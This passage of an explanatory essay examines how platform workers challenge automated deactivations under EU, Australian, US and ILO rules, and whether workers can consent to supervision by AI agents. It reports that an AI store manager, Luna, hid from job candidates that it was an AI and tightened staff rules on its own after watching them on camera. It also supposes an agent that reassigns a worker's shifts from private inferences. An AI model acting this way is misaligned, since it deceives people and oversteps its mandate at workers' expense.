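- It must consult the representatives of employed workers before it introduces an automated system or changes one substantially. If it has more than 250 workers in the country, it must also pay reasonable costs for an expert to help them.
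- It must review the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with the representatives' involvement.

The right to an expert could make a difference, because a union could use one to ask for the false rejection rate and the number of failures per worker. But representatives can't veto a system, and workers without representatives only get information. Self-employed workers have no right to consultation before a system starts. Many drivers are officially self-employed, so their right to consultation depends on another part of the directive, which presumes that they are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. The platform can try to prove otherwise.

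### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only three, leaving out Lithuania.

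Some of the other 23 states have made progress. Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already meet parts of the directive and about ten states had finished consultations or published plans. France was still drafting its law. A month before the deadline, Bronowicka and Kocher noted in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that the upper house of Germany's parliament had recently asked the government for a bill. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

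A worker normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has passed its own law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them will have to wait for their country to pass one.

### Australia: challenging a deactivation afterwards

In 2024 Australia's parliament gave platform workers who are not employees a right to challenge unfair deactivation. After six months of regular work on a platform, a worker can apply to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, within 21 days of losing access. Platforms should follow a deactivation code, which includes giving the worker reasons and a chance to respond. If the Commission finds a deactivation unfair, it can order the platform to restore the account and the worker's lost pay.

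Ittimani (2026) reports in *Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers*, published in The Guardian, that dozens of drivers have brought claims. Drivers complained that Uber was unfairly deactivating large numbers of them, and experts warned that it relied too much on automated systems. Uber has only a few hundred local staff for tens of thousands of drivers. The Commission has decided some cases in Uber's favour but has repeatedly criticised how quickly the company removes drivers.

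On 10 April 2026 the Commission ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider. Uber's staff had focused on the rider's automatically calculated customer rating, which had fallen below 85 per cent. They had not considered the rider's side, and the Commission called this "illogical and arbitrary". Uber declined to discuss individual cases but said it knew that losing access could affect people's livelihoods and that such decisions were "never made lightly".

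This case exposes a weakness in the EU rule, although it did not involve a face check. People had decided to remove the rider, so the removal might have been legal under a law that required only a human decision. The rider won because an outside body could ask whether those people had considered anything besides the number.

Suppose a platform uses a worker's last 20 ratings. Three bad ones leave the worker at 85 per cent positive, and a fourth lowers that to 80 per cent. The fourth customer might have been angry about cold food from the restaurant, which a reviewer would learn only by asking the worker.

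The Australian system is hard to assess overall because successful claims show that some deactivations were unfair, but not how many other workers had a good case and didn't apply. A worker has to find out about the right to challenge a deactivation, meet the deadline and manage without the income while waiting for a decision.

### American drivers without these rights

Most US platform workers have no comparable right, although a few places, such as Seattle, have passed deactivation laws. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) draws on interviews with 95 platform workers in 13 states between 2021 and 2023, and on a survey of 127 in Texas. Of those surveyed, 65 feared deactivation and 40 had lost access to a platform at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the platform later cleared them of wrongdoing.

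Human Rights Watch interprets the share of workers whom platforms cleared as a sign of a high error rate. That may be right, but the share is based on fewer than 20 people, and the survey sample was not random. Workers who lost their accounts for good may also have left platform work before the survey, which would make successful appeals look more common than they are. The figures cover deactivations for any reason, so they can't show how often face checks fail.

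The survey is better evidence of what an appeal is like. Most of the deactivated workers received no explanation or an inadequate one, and almost all struggled to understand how to appeal. They generally had to appeal through the app or by emailing call-centre staff, who had little authority to reverse a decision and so couldn't provide useful human review.

Even a prompt appeal can be too slow for people with so little money. The Texans earned a median of $5.12 an hour after subtracting expenses and the value of the benefits an employee would receive. At that rate, two weeks without work would cost a full-time worker about $410. Forty-four of the 127 said they couldn't cover a $400 emergency. The EU's two-week limit for a reply would help most of these workers get an answer, but some would already be behind on the rent by then.

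### The international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. Convention No. 193 covers pay, safety, social security and the use of algorithms to manage workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). It applies to self-employed people as well as employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026).

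Particle.news' *ILO Adopts First Binding Global Standards for Gig Workers* (2026) reports that platforms will have to disclose how automated systems affect work and pay. That would help workers in the many countries that have no such rule, but disclosure alone doesn't restore a deactivated account. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) notes that governments still have to decide whether to ratify the ILO convention and write it into their own law.

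### A false rejection on a Friday night

Suppose a driver plans to work six hours on Friday night and six on Saturday. The software wrongly rejects her selfie at the start of the first shift, and she can't accept any jobs.

| Where she works | Who restores access | How soon | Who pays for the lost hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, for Foodinho | Nobody needs to, because the company may not run the check | Not applicable | Not applicable |
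| An EU state that has adopted the directive | The platform, after a person reviews the case | A reply within two weeks of her request | Possibly the platform |
| An EU state that has not | The platform, if she invokes her GDPR rights | Usually a reply within a month | The driver, unless she wins damages |
| Australia | The platform, by choice or on the Commission's order | No fixed deadline | The platform, if the Commission orders it |
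| Most of the United States | The platform, if it chooses | No deadline | The driver |

The directive should help the driver most at the beginning, because a person has to make the decision before the platform suspends her. The platform could employ reviewers at night, or let her drive until someone has looked at the photographs. Letting her drive protects her income but might leave passengers with an impostor for the evening. A quick video call with a trained reviewer would be better for both the driver and her passengers.

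If the reviewer also gets it wrong and she complains on Saturday, she may not get a reply for two weeks. By then she could have lost two weekends and a third Friday night.

It isn't clear whether the platform would owe her anything for those shifts. The directive requires compensation where a platform can't correct an infringement. The platform might argue that it corrected the decision by reopening her account, and she could answer that this doesn't restore the Friday night shifts she lost. Her argument seems stronger, but national courts will have to decide.

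In Australia, a driver locked out of her Uber account could ask for lost pay, but she would be unlikely to start a tribunal case if Uber restored the account after she had lost only 12 hours' work. Drivers may therefore go unpaid for short lockouts even where the law offers a remedy.

Automatically compensating wrongly rejected drivers would be fairly cheap. If the check rejects genuine drivers 0.5 per cent of the time and each false rejection loses the driver 12 hours of work, the average loss is 3.6 minutes per check. For drivers who take one check per six-hour shift, that is 1 per cent of their pay. The platform could spread this cost across everyone who uses the service, whereas without compensation a few drivers lose a whole weekend's earnings. The platform would also pay less compensation whenever it fixed a bug or answered an appeal sooner.

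## Workers' consent when AI agents supervise them

A face check or an electronic visit verification (EVV) clock-in tests for something specified in advance, such as whether two photographs show the same person. AI agents are much more open-ended. An agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, cameras or a payment card. An agent that supervises people can combine any records it can access, draw conclusions nobody planned for, set tasks, talk to workers and decide when to make an exception to a rule.

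Suppose a care worker's phone dies during a visit. Under a hard edit, Medicaid doesn't pay until someone at her agency corrects the record. An AI agent could find the client's text thanking her for staying late, ask her when she left and correct the record that evening. But it might also infer that she is looking for another job, because she has stopped accepting evening shifts and has asked for copies of her payslips, and offer the best shifts to somebody else. She never agreed to that use of her records and might never find out about it.

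There is little direct evidence on how workers fare when AI agents supervise them. Most research on consent at work concerns simpler monitoring tools or systems that participants only imagined, so any conclusions it supports about agents are inferences.

### A shop and a café run by agents

The best-documented agent supervisors belong to Andon Labs, an AI safety startup in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company leased a shop, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's launch post, Luna did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them.

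Luna watched the staff through security cameras. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones after it saw a worker using one during a quiet hour. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, called this "dystopian". A single system watched the worker, wrote the rule and could later enforce it, though plenty of human managers would also have tightened the rules.

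In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that its AI agent Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But Luna had lost track of the handbook, and for months it gave the worker milder warnings and extra training. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

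Saying that an AI fired someone is therefore misleading. Luna first proposed the step its handbook called for, and the people who approved the dismissal had already steered the agent towards firing the worker. Their review was not independent, though it would probably satisfy a law that only requires a human decision. A worker in that position would also struggle to know whether to argue with the agent or the company.

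Andon Labs replayed the case with other models. The most advanced ones would also have recommended dismissal, while weaker ones were more hesitant, so whether a worker keeps a job might depend on which model the employer is using at the time. Press reports differ on whether the shop was run by Claude Opus 4.8 (The Star) or Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Stan), both made by Anthropic.

In Stockholm, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona sent the baristas instructions over Slack and lost track of what it had already ordered. It bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably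 explode. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They could laugh at these mistakes because Andon Labs paid for them, but if Mona had lost track of the hours they worked, they could have lost pay.

Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) reports the company as saying that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The café also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. These protections are to the company's credit, but they mean the experiments can't show what happens to workers who lack them.

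Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. That seems a little harsh, since Andon Labs has published embarrassing failures as well as successes. The two workplaces show that an agent can already hire people, watch them, write rules for them and recommend their dismissal. But both are small and run by one company that benefits from the publicity, so they can't show how agents usually treat workers.

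### Chatbots and cameras in ordinary workplaces

Much larger companies have automated parts of the manager's job, mostly with simpler systems than Luna. Fairwork (2025), an international research project that rates working conditions on platforms, interviewed 79 workers from 11 US platforms in ride-hailing, food delivery, elder care and healthcare. For drivers and couriers, a chatbot replaces most human management, including for disputing pay, canceling shifts and getting help in an emergency. Some platforms have no phone number or email address that workers can use on the job, and some workers worried that they couldn't contact the company at all if they lost access to the app.

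Fairwork gave none of the 11 platforms a point for fair management because it couldn't find enough evidence of due process. This doesn't prove that every platform's process was unfair, and the interviews were not a representative sample. But some of the stories show how much harm a rigid system can do. Kristin, a nursing assistant in Oregon whose name Fairwork changed, found shifts through the platform Clipboard Health. When she caught Covid-19, she couldn't work out how to cancel a shift in the app without losing attendance points, which would have reduced her access to work later that month. She asked the facility to cancel it, but the facility refused, and she went to work ill.

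An AI agent with the authority to cancel Kristin's shift without a penalty would have helped her more than a chatbot that can only follow a script. A person with that authority would have helped too, but the facility could have let her stay at home and chose not to. The person or agent handling such a request needs both the authority to make an exception and a reason to make it.

One platform in the study, Papa, sends companions to older people's homes. It had automated the behavioural assessments it uses to check workers, but has since gone back to having people verify them.

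Automated monitoring can also be much more detailed than a clock-in. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King announced a headset chatbot called Patty that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you and tells them when a soda fountain is running low. A cashier might welcome the soda alerts but resent the check on her manners, and both come through the same headset.

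Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Sutherland Healthcare Solutions in New Jersey. A remote worker alleges that the company fired her for refusing to let AI software photograph her through her webcam every three minutes, or 160 times in an eight-hour day. Her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus. The software is a monitoring tool, not an agent, but if her allegations are true, she had to accept the photographs to keep her job.

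### The conditions of valid consent

Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, borrow a definition of consent from Planned Parenthood, the American sexual health organisation. Consent must be:

- freely given, without pressure or manipulation;
- reversible at any time;
- informed, so the person understands what they are agreeing to;
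- enthusiastic;
- specific, since agreeing to one thing doesn't mean agreeing to another.

The researchers held six focus groups with 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India. One group shrank to a single interview. Participants imagined that their employer had introduced Amellio, an app that collects data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and offers insights into the worker's wellbeing. In this scenario, using the app was voluntary, but managers encouraged it. Participants then saw three possible improvements: a clearer consent screen, a meeting with a manager and one of the app's developers, and a law on employees' health data.

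Participants liked parts of each idea but doubted that any would let workers refuse freely. One said going to the meeting would be like "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another wouldn't explain their worries to a manager because that could reveal they were autistic. Participants wanted guarantees that nobody would suffer for refusing, an outside body to hold the employer to its promises, and group discussions instead of individual ones. Some doubted that workers could meaningfully consent to this kind of technology at all.

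Several participants also thought enthusiasm was unnecessary, because people often accept a trade-off without being keen on it. They are probably right. Few people are enthusiastic about timesheets, and if employers demanded enthusiasm, workers would feel more pressure to fake it. The other four conditions are a better test.

Amellio was imaginary. The participants were all white or Asian and highly educated, and most worked in technology. If people in fairly secure jobs feel unable to refuse an optional app, a home care worker earning $13 an hour would presumably find it harder to refuse an agent that assigns her shifts. The study included no such workers and no agents, so this is an inference.

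### How the conditions apply to an agent

One participant thought that managers shouldn't know who had signed up for Amellio, which would help keep consent freely given. This protection fails when the manager is an AI agent, because the same system requests the data and supervises the worker. It has a record of who refused and may make inferences from the refusal.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 workers falsify their hours, and 60 of those 100 refuse extra monitoring. Of the 900 honest workers, 180 refuse because they value their privacy, so 60 of the 240 refusals come from dishonest workers. An AI agent that learned this pattern would estimate a 25 per cent chance that a worker who refuses is dishonest, compared with 10 per cent for the whole workforce. Three-quarters of the workers who refuse would be honest people under extra suspicion, even if the employer had sincerely promised not to penalise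 them.

To make consent informed, a state can tell care workers which six facts an EVV record contains. Those facts can combine in 63 ways, counting each one on its own. Twenty kinds of record can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰ − 1). Most of these combinations would reveal nothing useful, but no employer could check them all beforehand and tell workers which ones would.

An employer could still tell workers which records the agent may open and which decisions it may influence, such as pay, shifts, warnings and dismissal. This list would be much shorter than an account of how the model reasons, and most workers would find it more useful. It would be incomplete, however, because data that seem harmless can reveal sensitive facts in combination, as one participant in the Amellio study pointed out. For example, an agent with no access to health records might infer an illness from sick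 days and slower work.

Some of the agent's inferences will also be wrong, and even a low error rate produces many errors over many inferences, as it does over many face checks. A courier who fails a face check knows that something has gone wrong, but a worker whom an agent wrongly rates as unreliable may notice only that they no longer get good shifts.

Consent should be specific to a purpose. A shop assistant might accept security cameras to prevent theft but not to police phone use. Luna's cameras served both purposes, and its new phone rule applied to people who had presumably taken the job under the old handbook. An instruction as broad as "make a profit" doesn't specify which uses of the footage are off limits to an agent.

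It would be better for the agent to ask for permission only when a new use of data could affect someone's pay, hours or job, and to leave all other new uses switched off. If it asked about every new use, people would tire of the requests. A participant in the Amellio study compared such requests to cookie notices on websites, which people end up accepting or rejecting without thinking.

Workers' consent is harder to reverse once an AI agent has drawn conclusions from their data. A company that stops using a face check can delete the stored photographs, but the agent's conclusions may survive in its notes, a performance score or next month's rota. An agent may also find information it had lost track of. Luna lost track of the handbook for months but found it again when Andon Labs told it to search. To honour a withdrawal of consent, an employer would need a log linking each decision to the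 data behind it, and would have to reconsider the decisions that relied on the withdrawn data.

These arguments are based on how agents work and on what people said about a hypothetical app. The shop illustrates some of the difficulties, but nobody tested whether its staff could refuse.

### What caregivers wanted from a sensing system

In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) asked professional caregivers to redesign an AI system for older people's homes. The system would combine cameras and other sensors with a voice assistant for the client and an app for the caregiver. In a demonstration video, it predicted that a man was at risk of falling and alerted his caregiver, who was doing the laundry. Nobody has built this system, so the study is evidence of caregivers' hopes and fears, not of how an agent would treat them.

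Twenty-four people took part in workshops in late 2024. Eighteen were aides who worked in clients' homes, and six were certified nursing assistants, who work in care facilities. All the home aides were Pacific Islanders who spoke Tongan and English, and all but one of the 24 were women.

Home aides work alone in clients' homes with few witnesses, and several saw cameras as protection. One said that families don't believe aides who complain about rude clients, and that footage could prove the aides right. Another described racist clients who pinch and hit, and thought these clients would behave better on camera. A third wanted to use the system's record of her hours to support a request for a raise.

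But the aides also feared that families or agencies would watch the footage without knowing what had led up to it. One complained that relatives already sent texts criticising how she handled their mother. Another said that cameras would make caregivers "slaves to the camera". Devices without cameras could expose aides too. In a warm-up exercise, the researchers introduced an imaginary toilet that monitored older people's nutrition and stress. Some aides immediately realised that it could reveal that they sometimes used the bathroom when clients had forbidden it. An aide could lose her job over this, even though the toilet was not meant to monitor aides.

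Their designs gave caregivers more control over when the system watched them and what other people made of it:

- a sign that lights up when the family is watching;
- buttons to mute the sound or turn off the camera;
- a button for recording what the caregiver was doing, so that viewers have some context;
- separate cameras for the caregiver and the client, with different privacy settings;
- dummy cameras that make clients behave better but don't record anyone.

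Participants disagreed about how closely the system should supervise them. One wanted it to remind caregivers who were neglecting their duties before it alerted the family. Others called this kind of monitoring micromanagement. Some home aides rejected the system altogether because they expected it to cut their hours or replace them. One, who later suggested "Kick the robot," asked whether it would take away her job.

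These buttons don't prove that caregivers prefer technical controls to legal ones. The researchers encouraged participants to reject the system if they wanted to, but the rules of the final design exercise didn't allow them to propose new laws. The sample is also small, and all the home aides in it came from the same ethnic and language group.

The designs raise another difficulty because caregivers wanted more monitoring of their clients. They proposed body cameras, ankle monitors and even a leash. One approved of a system that would catch a client with diabetes secretly eating chocolate. Many of these ideas were meant to keep clients safe, particularly those with dementia. But a caregiver can't consent on her client's behalf, and a camera that reassures her may take away what privacy the client has left.

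### Individual consent with real alternatives

The best argument for individual consent is that people want different things. Some caregivers would feel safer with a camera and others would feel spied on, so any single rule would leave some of them worse off. If a worker could choose a human supervisor for the same pay, hours and prospects, her consent to an agent would be meaningful.

Such an alternative is hard to provide. Evidence from simpler systems, such as Serco's face scans and web entry for EVV, suggests that employers and states often don't tell people about their alternatives, and that some alternatives are slow or awkward. When the supervisor is an agent, the alternative may also be incomplete. A shop assistant who reports to a human manager still appears on the cameras the agent watches, and the agent may still write the rota.

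To test whether its workers' consent was genuine, an employer could compare the pay, shifts and dismissals of those who accepted supervision by an AI agent with those of similar workers who refused. It could also randomly assign workers to choose either in view of their manager or in confidence, with only an outside body knowing their answer. If 90 per cent accepted in view of their manager and 60 per cent in confidence, roughly 30 in every 100 workers would have agreed because they were being watched. A very small gap, and equal treatment of those who refused, would be good evidence that individual consent can work. Nobody seems to have tried this with an AI agent.

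### Collective agreements and legal limits

Critics of individual consent think better consent forms and buttons can't make up for an employer's power to dismiss workers. Sum and colleagues found that workers who disliked monitoring complained to one another, tricked the software, worked more slowly or quit. These tactics sometimes helped individuals, but they took effort and skill, exposed people to discipline and left the monitoring in place. The researchers therefore support collective action and stronger laws. They studied simpler tools than AI agents, and an agent that can read messages and notice unusual patterns might well make it harder for individuals to resist.

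A collective agreement can address some problems that an individual worker can't. A union can ask for the agent's error rates, hire an expert and object without exposing any single worker. The union and employer could also agree on which decisions the agent may influence, without listing every possible inference. The agreement could require notice before the employer changes the model or the agent changes a rule. Under such an agreement, Luna's phone rule would have started as a proposal to the staff.

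However, a majority can agree to something that harms a minority. If most of a shop's staff liked the cameras, their agreement might do little to protect an autistic colleague whose behaviour the software misread. Many home aides have no union, and they rarely meet each other at work.

Legal limits protect people who can't bargain. A law could ban an agent from using union membership or health in decisions about shifts. Regulators could test whether the ban worked by giving the agent many pairs of files, identical except that one mentions a union meeting, and comparing its recommendations. Andon Labs has already shown that a company can rerun an agent's decision with different models, so rerunning it with different facts should be feasible, which it isn't for a human manager's decision.

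Laws can be too blunt. For example, a total ban on cameras in clients' homes would take away protection against violent clients that some aides want. Participants in the Amellio study disagreed about regulation. One argued that employers fear lawsuits, while another expected companies to lie. Researchers could settle the matter by comparing similar workplaces with and without a collective agreement, before and after they introduced an AI agent. They could measure wrongful discipline, the time needed to correct errors, and whether workers felt able to object.

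*Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) reports that California recently passed four laws setting early limits on automation at work. It also describes a report by research and labour organisations which found that employers in the state often use AI monitoring without workers' knowledge or consent. Workers can't refuse a system they have never heard of, which is a strong reason to start with a legal duty to disclose it.

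On present evidence, the law should ban the most harmful uses, collective agreements should settle how the AI agent supervises people, and individuals should choose within those limits. An aide could then decide when to turn a camera on, but she wouldn't have to negotiate alone over whether an agent may dismiss her. This conclusion is mostly inferred from simpler systems, and good results from the tests of individual consent would weaken it.

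### Whether a capable agent could lighten the burden

On a more optimistic view, agents could remove much of the harm that makes consent important. Many of the worst problems with EVV and face checks come from systems that can't understand an explanation. A capable agent could recognize that a worker clocked out at a restaurant because a doctor's appointment had run late, or that a courier's selfie was dark because the street was poorly lit. It could answer at midnight, in the worker's own language, and correct the mistake before payday.

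The direct evidence on this is thin and mixed. Luna was more patient than most human managers would have been, and it offered training before discipline. But it was patient partly because it forgot its own rules, and a worker can't rely on leniency that ends when somebody tells the agent to search its memory. Luna also forgot to schedule any staff for the shop's second day, according to Moneywise. In Stockholm, the baristas had to check their supervisor's work, which added to their burden.

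Models improve quickly, so better ones may well fix these mistakes, and a café's egg order is poor evidence of what agents can do. Two other problems would remain even if the agent never forgot anything.

An AI agent needs more information about a worker to work out why she was late, which might include her messages, her client's care plan and perhaps a doctor's letter. An employer could therefore reduce false accusations by collecting more private information, and workers would have to decide whether to accept that trade-off. Sometimes a simpler rule avoids the choice. For example, California's main home care programme pays workers for the hours they report, so they don't need an agent to restore their pay after a failed check-in.

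The agent's goal is also a problem, because an agent that understands a worker's circumstances can use them to help her or to find the lowest pay she will accept. According to The Star, Petersson said that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless and to follow goals, and warned that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. His own experiment didn't show this behaviour, so this is a forecast. But a company that loses nothing when an honest worker goes unpaid has little reason to instruct its agent to protect workers.

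A trial could test whether agents lighten the burden. A home care agency could randomly send half its failed clock-ins to office staff and half to an agent with the authority to approve payment at once. Researchers would record how long workers waited to be paid, how much unpaid time they spent on corrections and how much personal data the agent opened. They would also add invented visits to find out how many false claims were approved.

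Suppose the agent handles 1,000 failed clock-ins for visits worth $50 each, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are invented. If it approves 98 per cent of the genuine visits and 40 per cent of the invented ones, it pays $46,550 for genuine visits without delay and $1,000 for invented ones. Many agencies and most of their workers would accept that. A person with the power to overrule the agent would still need to review the evidence for the other 19 genuine visits.
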